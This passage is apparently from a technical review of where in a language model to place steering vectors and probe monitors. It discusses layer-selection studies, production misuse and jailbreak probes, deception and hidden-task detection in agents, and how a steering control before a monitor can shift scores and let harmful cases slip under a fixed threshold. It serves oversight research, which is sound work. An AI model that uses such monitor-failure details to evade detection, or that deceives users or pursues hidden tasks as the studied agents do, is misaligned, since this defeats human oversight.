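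Across all five models, the method with trial steering averaged 81.3 per cent and TopoSteer averaged 78.9 per cent. All six behaviours took an average of 15.9 minutes per model with trial steering and 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer. Predicting the layer therefore saves only a few minutes for one-word answers, but it could save far more for long texts, which take longer to generate and score.

The paper reports that the version of TopoSteer that uses only directions beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, covering five models and one to three steered layers. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. These results fit poorly with the paper's argument that LayerNavigator goes wrong by ignoring the lengths of the differences.

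Nguyen and colleagues also tried many other geometric scores. When they chose the best score for each model and behaviour after seeing the results, it matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, but no single score was best throughout. With so many scores, some will identify a good layer by chance.

### A last layer that wins

The largest gain in the table, from 64.3 to 71.8 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B, came from steering at the last layer. The directions-only version chose this layer, numbered 35 in a 36-layer model, for all six behaviours. Steering at layers nearer the middle, which the other methods mostly chose, barely improved the result or made it worse. In the joy experiment, by contrast, steering at the last layer did not work.

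The kind of answer may explain the difference. A vector at the last layer can make "Yes" more or less likely, but it pushes in the same direction on every question, and "Yes" is the wanted answer to only about half of them. The vector can still raise the average if the unsteered model is biased towards one word.

Suppose the model gives the wanted answer 30 per cent of the time when that answer is "Yes" and 98 per cent of the time when it is "No", an average of 64 per cent. A vector that triples the odds of "Yes" on every question changes these figures to 56 and 94 per cent. The average rises to 75 per cent, although the model has become no better at telling which answer fits the behaviour. Separate results for the two answers would test for this effect, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report them.

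How joyful an 80-token paragraph sounds doesn't depend on a choice between two words, so intervening at the last layer is less useful there. A rule for choosing layers that researchers have tested only on one-word answers may therefore fail on longer texts.

### What four explanations predict

The methods so far draw on different ideas about why depth matters. The table shows what each idea predicts on its own and a finding that counts against it.

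| Explanation | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Finding against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: steering works where a probe can read the concept | Weak | Stronger | Strong as long as the probe is accurate | In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the joy vector did no better than a random one at the layer with the best probe |
| Remaining computation: more later layers can act on the vector | Strongest | Weaker | Weakest | In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for "Paris" worked at layer 22 but not at the middle layer |
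| Correction: later layers cancel part of the vector | Weakest | Stronger | Strongest | The joy vector failed at the last layer, where no later layer could cancel it |
| Geometry of the examples: steering works where the contrast pairs have the right arrangement | Depends on the pairs | Depends on the pairs | Depends on the pairs | At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, removing a small part of the refusal vector turned a fall in refusals into a rise |

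The last finding is evidence against using geometry to predict the effective layer. The contrast pairs were the same in both cases, so any score computed from them would be the same at layer 10, yet steering there could either backfire or succeed. The difference came from how the later layers responded to the removed part, which the arrangement of the examples doesn't show.

Each of these findings shows that a factor can't explain the pattern alone, but the factor may still contribute. The explanation that later layers correct the change has some further support. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma-2-27B resisted steering more often when it was applied at layer 22 than at layer 34. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering at layer 33 gave clearer examples of resistance than steering at layer 50. The paper suggests that an earlier change leaves more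 layers to correct it. But its vectors for the Llama model came from a sparse autoencoder trained at layer 50, so they may not fit layer 33, which could also make them easier to resist.

Combining explanations makes the result harder to test because it can fit more patterns of data. Intervening early leaves more layers to act on the change, while intervening late leaves fewer layers to correct it. A formula with an adjustable weight for each factor could therefore place the most effective layer almost anywhere. It would be predictive only if researchers measured each factor without using the steering results, or set the weights on some models and tested them on others.

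For small steering vectors, one could avoid analysing the weights and instead compute the gradient of the wanted answer's log-odds with respect to the residual stream at each layer. The dot product of this gradient with the layer's steering vector estimates how much the vector will change the log-odds. The estimate includes the direct term, the responses of later layers and any correction, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all layers. It would be least reliable for large vectors and long answers, and it could be used to choose a layer but would not show why that layer works. Nguyen and colleagues did not include such an estimate in their comparison, though it would have been a natural alternative to scores that ignore the later layers.

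## Monitors and controls attached to one layer

A probe can serve as a monitor by scoring a model's activations while people use the model and raising an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Companies like such monitors because the model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is running a small classifier. A bad choice of layer is harder to notice with a monitor than with a steering vector, because the monitor may just raise no alerts, while the steering vector visibly fails to change the model's behaviour.

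### How existing monitors choose their layer

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes for Google that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one fixed layer, which the researchers describe only as "from the middle of the model". Their account of the method doesn't compare this layer with others.

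They concentrated on how the probe combines tokens, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One of their designs computes

score = Σ(k) max(j) v(k)·y(j)

where y(j) is the transformed activation at token j and each v(k) is a learned vector. Taking the maximum over tokens, rather than an average, stops a long harmless document from diluting a short harmful passage.

Google's design uses the probe alone only for clear cases. It passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Referring 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, also combines probes with separate classifiers, and according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January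 2026*, both companies have deployed systems in which a probe screens first. In such a system, a harmful prompt that the probe scores below the lower threshold passes without reaching the second stage.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared two ways of reusing a model's own activations to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Linear probes at intermediate layers did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size. Retraining the final layer as a detector beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. The second method trains a whole layer rather than just a linear probe, so its better result doesn't show that the end of the model is the best place to read activations.

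Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared only three layers. Their monitor reads activations from Beam, a Reflection AI model, and updates a small recurrent network at every token. They divided conversations into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each one. They then set the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations would trigger an alert. At this threshold, the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks in new conversations, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7 per cent. When the limit was 1 per cent, the monitor caught 65.0 per cent.

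The monitor reads the residual stream as it enters layer 26. The researchers tried layers 23, 26 and 30 with six probe designs, in 648 configurations altogether. Three designs did best at layer 26 and the other three at layer 30, so the best layer depended on the probe design even when the model and task were the same. The paper doesn't give scores for each layer, so the differences may be tiny. The researchers also tested only three nearby layers, so a much earlier or later one might work better.

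In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with a conflicting order from an apparent authority. A judge model marked reports that misled the user. To build a monitor, the researchers replayed the transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on its layer 27 activations. In the main text, they neither explain why they chose this layer nor compare it with another.

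The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 transcripts of Gemini models, 37 of which contained such a claim. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 5 per cent of neutral turns, it caught all 37 cases. When the false-alarm rate was lowered to 2 per cent, it caught 56.8 per cent of them, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent, or seven cases.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few harmful cases, because AUROC averages over all thresholds while a monitor uses one, usually a strict one. A few harmless turns with very high scores are enough to push that threshold above many of the harmful cases. Ranking layers by AUROC may therefore pick the wrong layer for a monitor with a strict threshold. The per-turn rates also understate how often false alarms occur in whole transcripts. Transcripts in this benchmark average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent,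 a rate of 2 per cent per turn would produce at least one in 28 per cent of harmless transcripts of that length.

Layer 27 is a layer of GLM-4.7-Flash, which reads the transcript that Gemini wrote. The result is evidence that GLM-4.7-Flash can recognize false claims, but it is not evidence about which layer of Gemini to monitor.

### One layer for detection and five for steering

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the layers for the two purposes separately. They used the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and studied three properties:

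- For deception, the model processed the same true fact after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The last five words of the fact were missing, so that it could still end either way.
- For high stakes, the examples were user messages about serious or minor situations, such as a failing dam or the design of a park.
- For sycophancy, a professor stated a belief and the assistant either went along with a false claim or gave the truth. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed.

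The detection layer was the earliest one with the highest AUROC in cross-validation, for a probe based on the difference between class averages. To choose the layers for steering, they asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". They then steered transcripts without the behaviour and calculated

effect = (D(steered) − D(without)) / (D(with) − D(without))

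An effect of 1 means that steering shifted the model's verdict by the average difference between the two kinds of transcript. They steered at one layer at a time and found that the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so they chose the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

| Property | Detection layer | AUROC when selecting the layer | Steered layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
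| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For two of the three properties, the best layer for detection was therefore nine or ten layers after the last steered one. For deception, the detection layer matched the steered layers, but this depends partly on the selection rule. Every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so a slightly different set of examples could have moved the detection layer well past the steered layers.

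The steering measure also favours early layers. Bajwa and Poesio added the vector only to the tokens of the transcript and read the verdict at a later token, so attention had to carry the effect there. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama models, the second half of the layers has little effect on later tokens. A late layer could therefore score badly on this measure and still be a good place to steer an answer as the model generates it. Bajwa and Poesio later steered generated answers at every token, but they kept the layers they had already chosen.

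For detection, they tested five probes that computed the direction and combined the tokens in different ways. The next table gives the best probe for each property on new kinds of text: role-playing scenarios for deception, real conversations for high stakes, and arithmetic questions for sycophancy.

| Property | AUROC, familiar text | Caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC, new text | Caught at 1% false alarms |
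|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | too few examples | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| High stakes | 0.993 | 86.2% | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 86.2% | 0.879 | 20.0% |

The deception probes did much better on a second set of new examples, in which honest and deceptive cases differed only in their instructions, as in training. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on this set. A perfect score in the layer sweep predicted success on similar text but not on the role-playing scenarios. Because the sweep used only familiar text, another layer might have generalized better.

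Steering changed the model's verdict more than its behaviour. On real conversations, doubling the standard dose of the high-stakes vector had an effect of 1.34 on the verdict. But when the model wrote replies under the same steering, a judge model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the coherence rating fell from 6.21 to 3.92. On text like the training examples, the behaviour rating rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54.

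The two measures gave opposite results for sycophancy. At the standard dose, the difference between class averages raised judged sycophancy on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42 but moved the model's verdict in the opposite direction (an effect of −0.92). Many of these replies were barely coherent. The ratings are averages over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human raters.

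Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the model's perception matters for a monitor and its behaviour matters for a control. They chose their steering layers by the model's verdict rather than its behaviour, so by that standard the choice is untested for a control. They also tried only to induce each behaviour, whereas a safety control would usually have to suppress one.

### When the control comes after the monitor

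The order of the monitor and the control determines what each can do. Suppose a monitor reads the residual stream as it enters layer m, and a control adds a vector αv to the stream as it enters layer c.

If the control's layer c comes after the monitor's layer m, the control can't affect the monitor's score for the current token, because the model has already computed everything the monitor reads. The monitor's threshold therefore stays valid for that token, but the monitor can't show whether the control worked.

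This remains true at later tokens as long as the text is the same, because attention in any layer before m uses only vectors from that layer at earlier tokens, and the control hasn't changed those either. Within the model, a change can spread to higher layers and later tokens, but never to lower layers. For a fixed transcript, a monitor at layer 12 would give exactly the same scores with or without a control at layer 20.

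Placing the monitor at an earlier layer than the control suits a control that the monitor triggers. The monitor can score a token at layer 12 and switch on the control at layer 20 while the model is still processing that token. If the control is at layer 8, the model has already passed that layer when the monitor scores the token, so the control can start only with the next token unless the system runs the current one again.

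### When the control comes before the monitor

If c comes before m, the monitor reads a stream that the control has changed. For a small vector and a linear probe with weights w, the change in the score is approximately

α w·(I + J(m−1)) ··· (I + J(c)) v

When a control adds a vector at one layer and a probe reads a later layer, the probe's score may change a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the probe's weights and on how the layers in between transform the vector. Those layers can remove much of the vector, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the control had no effect.

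The danger is that the control shifts every score and leaves the threshold where it was. Suppose that the scores of harmless texts average 0 and those of harmful texts average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution. The operator has set the threshold at 2.05. This is what happens if a control changes all scores by the same amount:

| Shift in all scores | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts caught |
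|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 0 | 2% | 83% |
| +1 | 15% | 97% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. A test that reports only AUROC would therefore not reveal the problem. The operator can correct a constant shift by moving the threshold. But if the shift varies between prompts, for instance because the control is on for only some of them, the ranking changes too and no single threshold restores the original performance.

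A formula in *Steering Awareness* (2025) helps to estimate how large the shift can be. The paper asks when a linear readout can detect that someone has added αv to the residual stream. If activations vary normally with covariance Σ, the best readout shifts by

α √(v′Σ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. No linear probe at the steered layer can shift by more than this. Because of the inverse, even a short vector can have a large effect on a probe if it lies in a direction where activations normally vary little. Many working vectors are not short either. The function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were much larger than the natural change, so a probe placed after them would probably receive inputs unlike those in its training data.

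Even without a control, the same threshold can produce different false-positive rates on different data. The monitor by Alfano and colleagues, with its threshold fixed in advance at the 5 per cent setting, flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless conversations from the researchers' own synthetic data, 6.9 per cent of those from real deployments and 19.3 per cent of those from one outside supplier. The last figure had a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

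A monitor also cannot show whether a control works if both use the same direction. Bajwa and Poesio set their standard dose so that it moves the average activation of one class exactly onto that of the other. At the steered layer, a probe along that direction would therefore give the average honest text, after steering, the same score as the average deceptive text, whatever the model went on to write. The probe would detect only the added vector, so researchers need another measure, such as the model's answers.

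### How generated text reaches every layer

A control can affect the layers below it only through the text the model generates. If the control changes which token the model picks, every layer processes the new token on the next run, so the monitor can respond to the control's effect, though at least one token late. If the control only changes the probabilities and the model still picks the same token, the control's effect doesn't reach the monitor.

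The delay can matter when each token has consequences, as when an agent sends a command. Alfano and colleagues release a token to the user only after its score has arrived, so the monitor can act before anyone sees the text. The score is still based on the layers up to 26. With 64 users at once and the probe on one of the model's own processors, this raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

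Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) add text to make a model's activations easier to read. After each step an agent takes, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and a ready-made answer, once "Yes" and once "No". Attention can bring information about earlier steps to these tokens, where a probe reads it. The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

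This subtraction removes whatever both versions have in common, so it might also remove part of the shift caused by an earlier control if that control affects both answers about equally. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't propose it for this purpose, and it requires extra computation for every step.

### Monitors that read several layers

A monitor can read more than one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six, at 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. They trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false, and compared four designs.

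The two simpler designs train a separate probe at each of the six layers, read only the last token, and average the six results. One uses linear probes and the other uses small neural networks. A third design, EFC, joins the activations of all six layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses the averages and covariances of these numbers across tokens.

The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads the activations as a grid of tokens and layers. In each of its four blocks, attention first runs along the tokens, separately for each layer, and then along the layers, separately for each token. With T tokens and six layers, this takes about

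6T² + 36T

comparisons per block, instead of 36T² if every cell of the grid attended to every other. For 1,000 tokens, that is 6 million instead of 36 million. The cost still grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the cost of EFC grows in proportion to it.

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which an agent may also have instructions to pursue a harmful hidden task. The probes had to separate the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards from all other steps. The differences between designs were largest when the agent was Kimi K3:

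| Probe for Kimi K3 | What it reads together | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | one layer, last token | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Average of small networks | one layer, last token | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| EFC | six layers, many tokens | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | six layers, many tokens | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The number of parameters can't explain the whole gain, since the set of small networks has more parameters than either of the last two designs. But the better probes differ from the simpler ones by both combining layers and reading many tokens. An axial probe restricted to one layer would show how much of the gain comes from each difference.

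The simpler probes were also not fully tuned. Their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, and for Kimi K3, other settings would have raised the small networks' average AUROC on held-out training data from 0.917 to 0.946. The axial probe reached 0.999 on the same kind of data, so better settings would probably have narrowed the gap but not closed it. It's also unclear how the best single layer would compare, because the scores for the two baselines are averages over six layers.

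On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the average of linear probes caught the most hidden-task steps of any detector tested at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Reading layers jointly is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody knows which layer is best, but it hasn't been necessary for every model.

Even the largest of these probes takes little compute compared with a second language model. On Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters, which is about 300 times as many as the six linear probes but only 0.002 per cent of the model's parameter count. However, the system has to pass on six activation vectors per token instead of one.

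A monitor that reads several layers also doesn't avoid the problem of ordering. With a control at half depth, the first two of the six layers the probe reads would be unaffected and the other four would shift. This disagreement might help a probe detect that the control is active, but it would be absent from the training data of a probe trained without the control. In an 80-layer model, the six layers are also about ten layers apart, so the probe can miss something that one layer writes and the next reverses.

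### Consequences for choosing and checking layers

The advice in this part is inferred from the architecture and these results. None of the studies tested a monitor and a control together.

Developers should test monitors and controls separately. For a monitor, they should compare the share of cases it catches at each layer, on text unlike the training data and at the false-alarm rate they plan to use. For a control, they should measure the answers the model generates, including their coherence. If both run in the same model, developers also need to recalibrate the monitor's threshold with the control switched on. Placing the monitor before the control avoids most of this work, but developers then need a second measurement, either after the control or of the generated text, to find out whether the control had any effect.

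Anyone who attaches a monitor or control to one layer should repeat the layer sweep whenever they change the model. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, the same sweep selected layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how well probes can tell test prompts from ordinary use. In five models the probes worked best somewhere between the middle and the end. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe at the last token worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, including any middle layer carried over from another model.

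A new probe design or target behaviour is also a reason to repeat the sweep, because the best layer differed between designs for Beam and between behaviours in Llama. The sweep needs safeguards against results that look good by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 prompts, so it reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how high accuracy could get by chance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) fixed its main probe for a set of agent tasks at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B without using the calibration or test data. This prevents the choice of layer from biasing the test results, but it isn't evidence that layer 14 is the best choice.

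When a probe raises no alarm, developers shouldn't conclude that later layers compute nothing of concern. The probe may have missed something that was readable at its layer, as the AgentDecept probe did in 16 of 37 cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Or the model may not have computed the relevant result by that layer. In some models the answer still changes in the last quarter of the layers, after a monitor in the middle has given its score.

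The residual streams at layer m, taken over all tokens, fully determine what the later layers will compute for the next token, so a monitor there could in principle recover any later result. But extracting a result that the model hasn't yet computed could require repeating the work of the remaining layers, which a probe with a few thousand or even a few million parameters generally can't do. A second probe near the output would detect some of what a probe at a middle layer misses. A monitor that reads the text covers the output of every layer, but only after the model has produced it.
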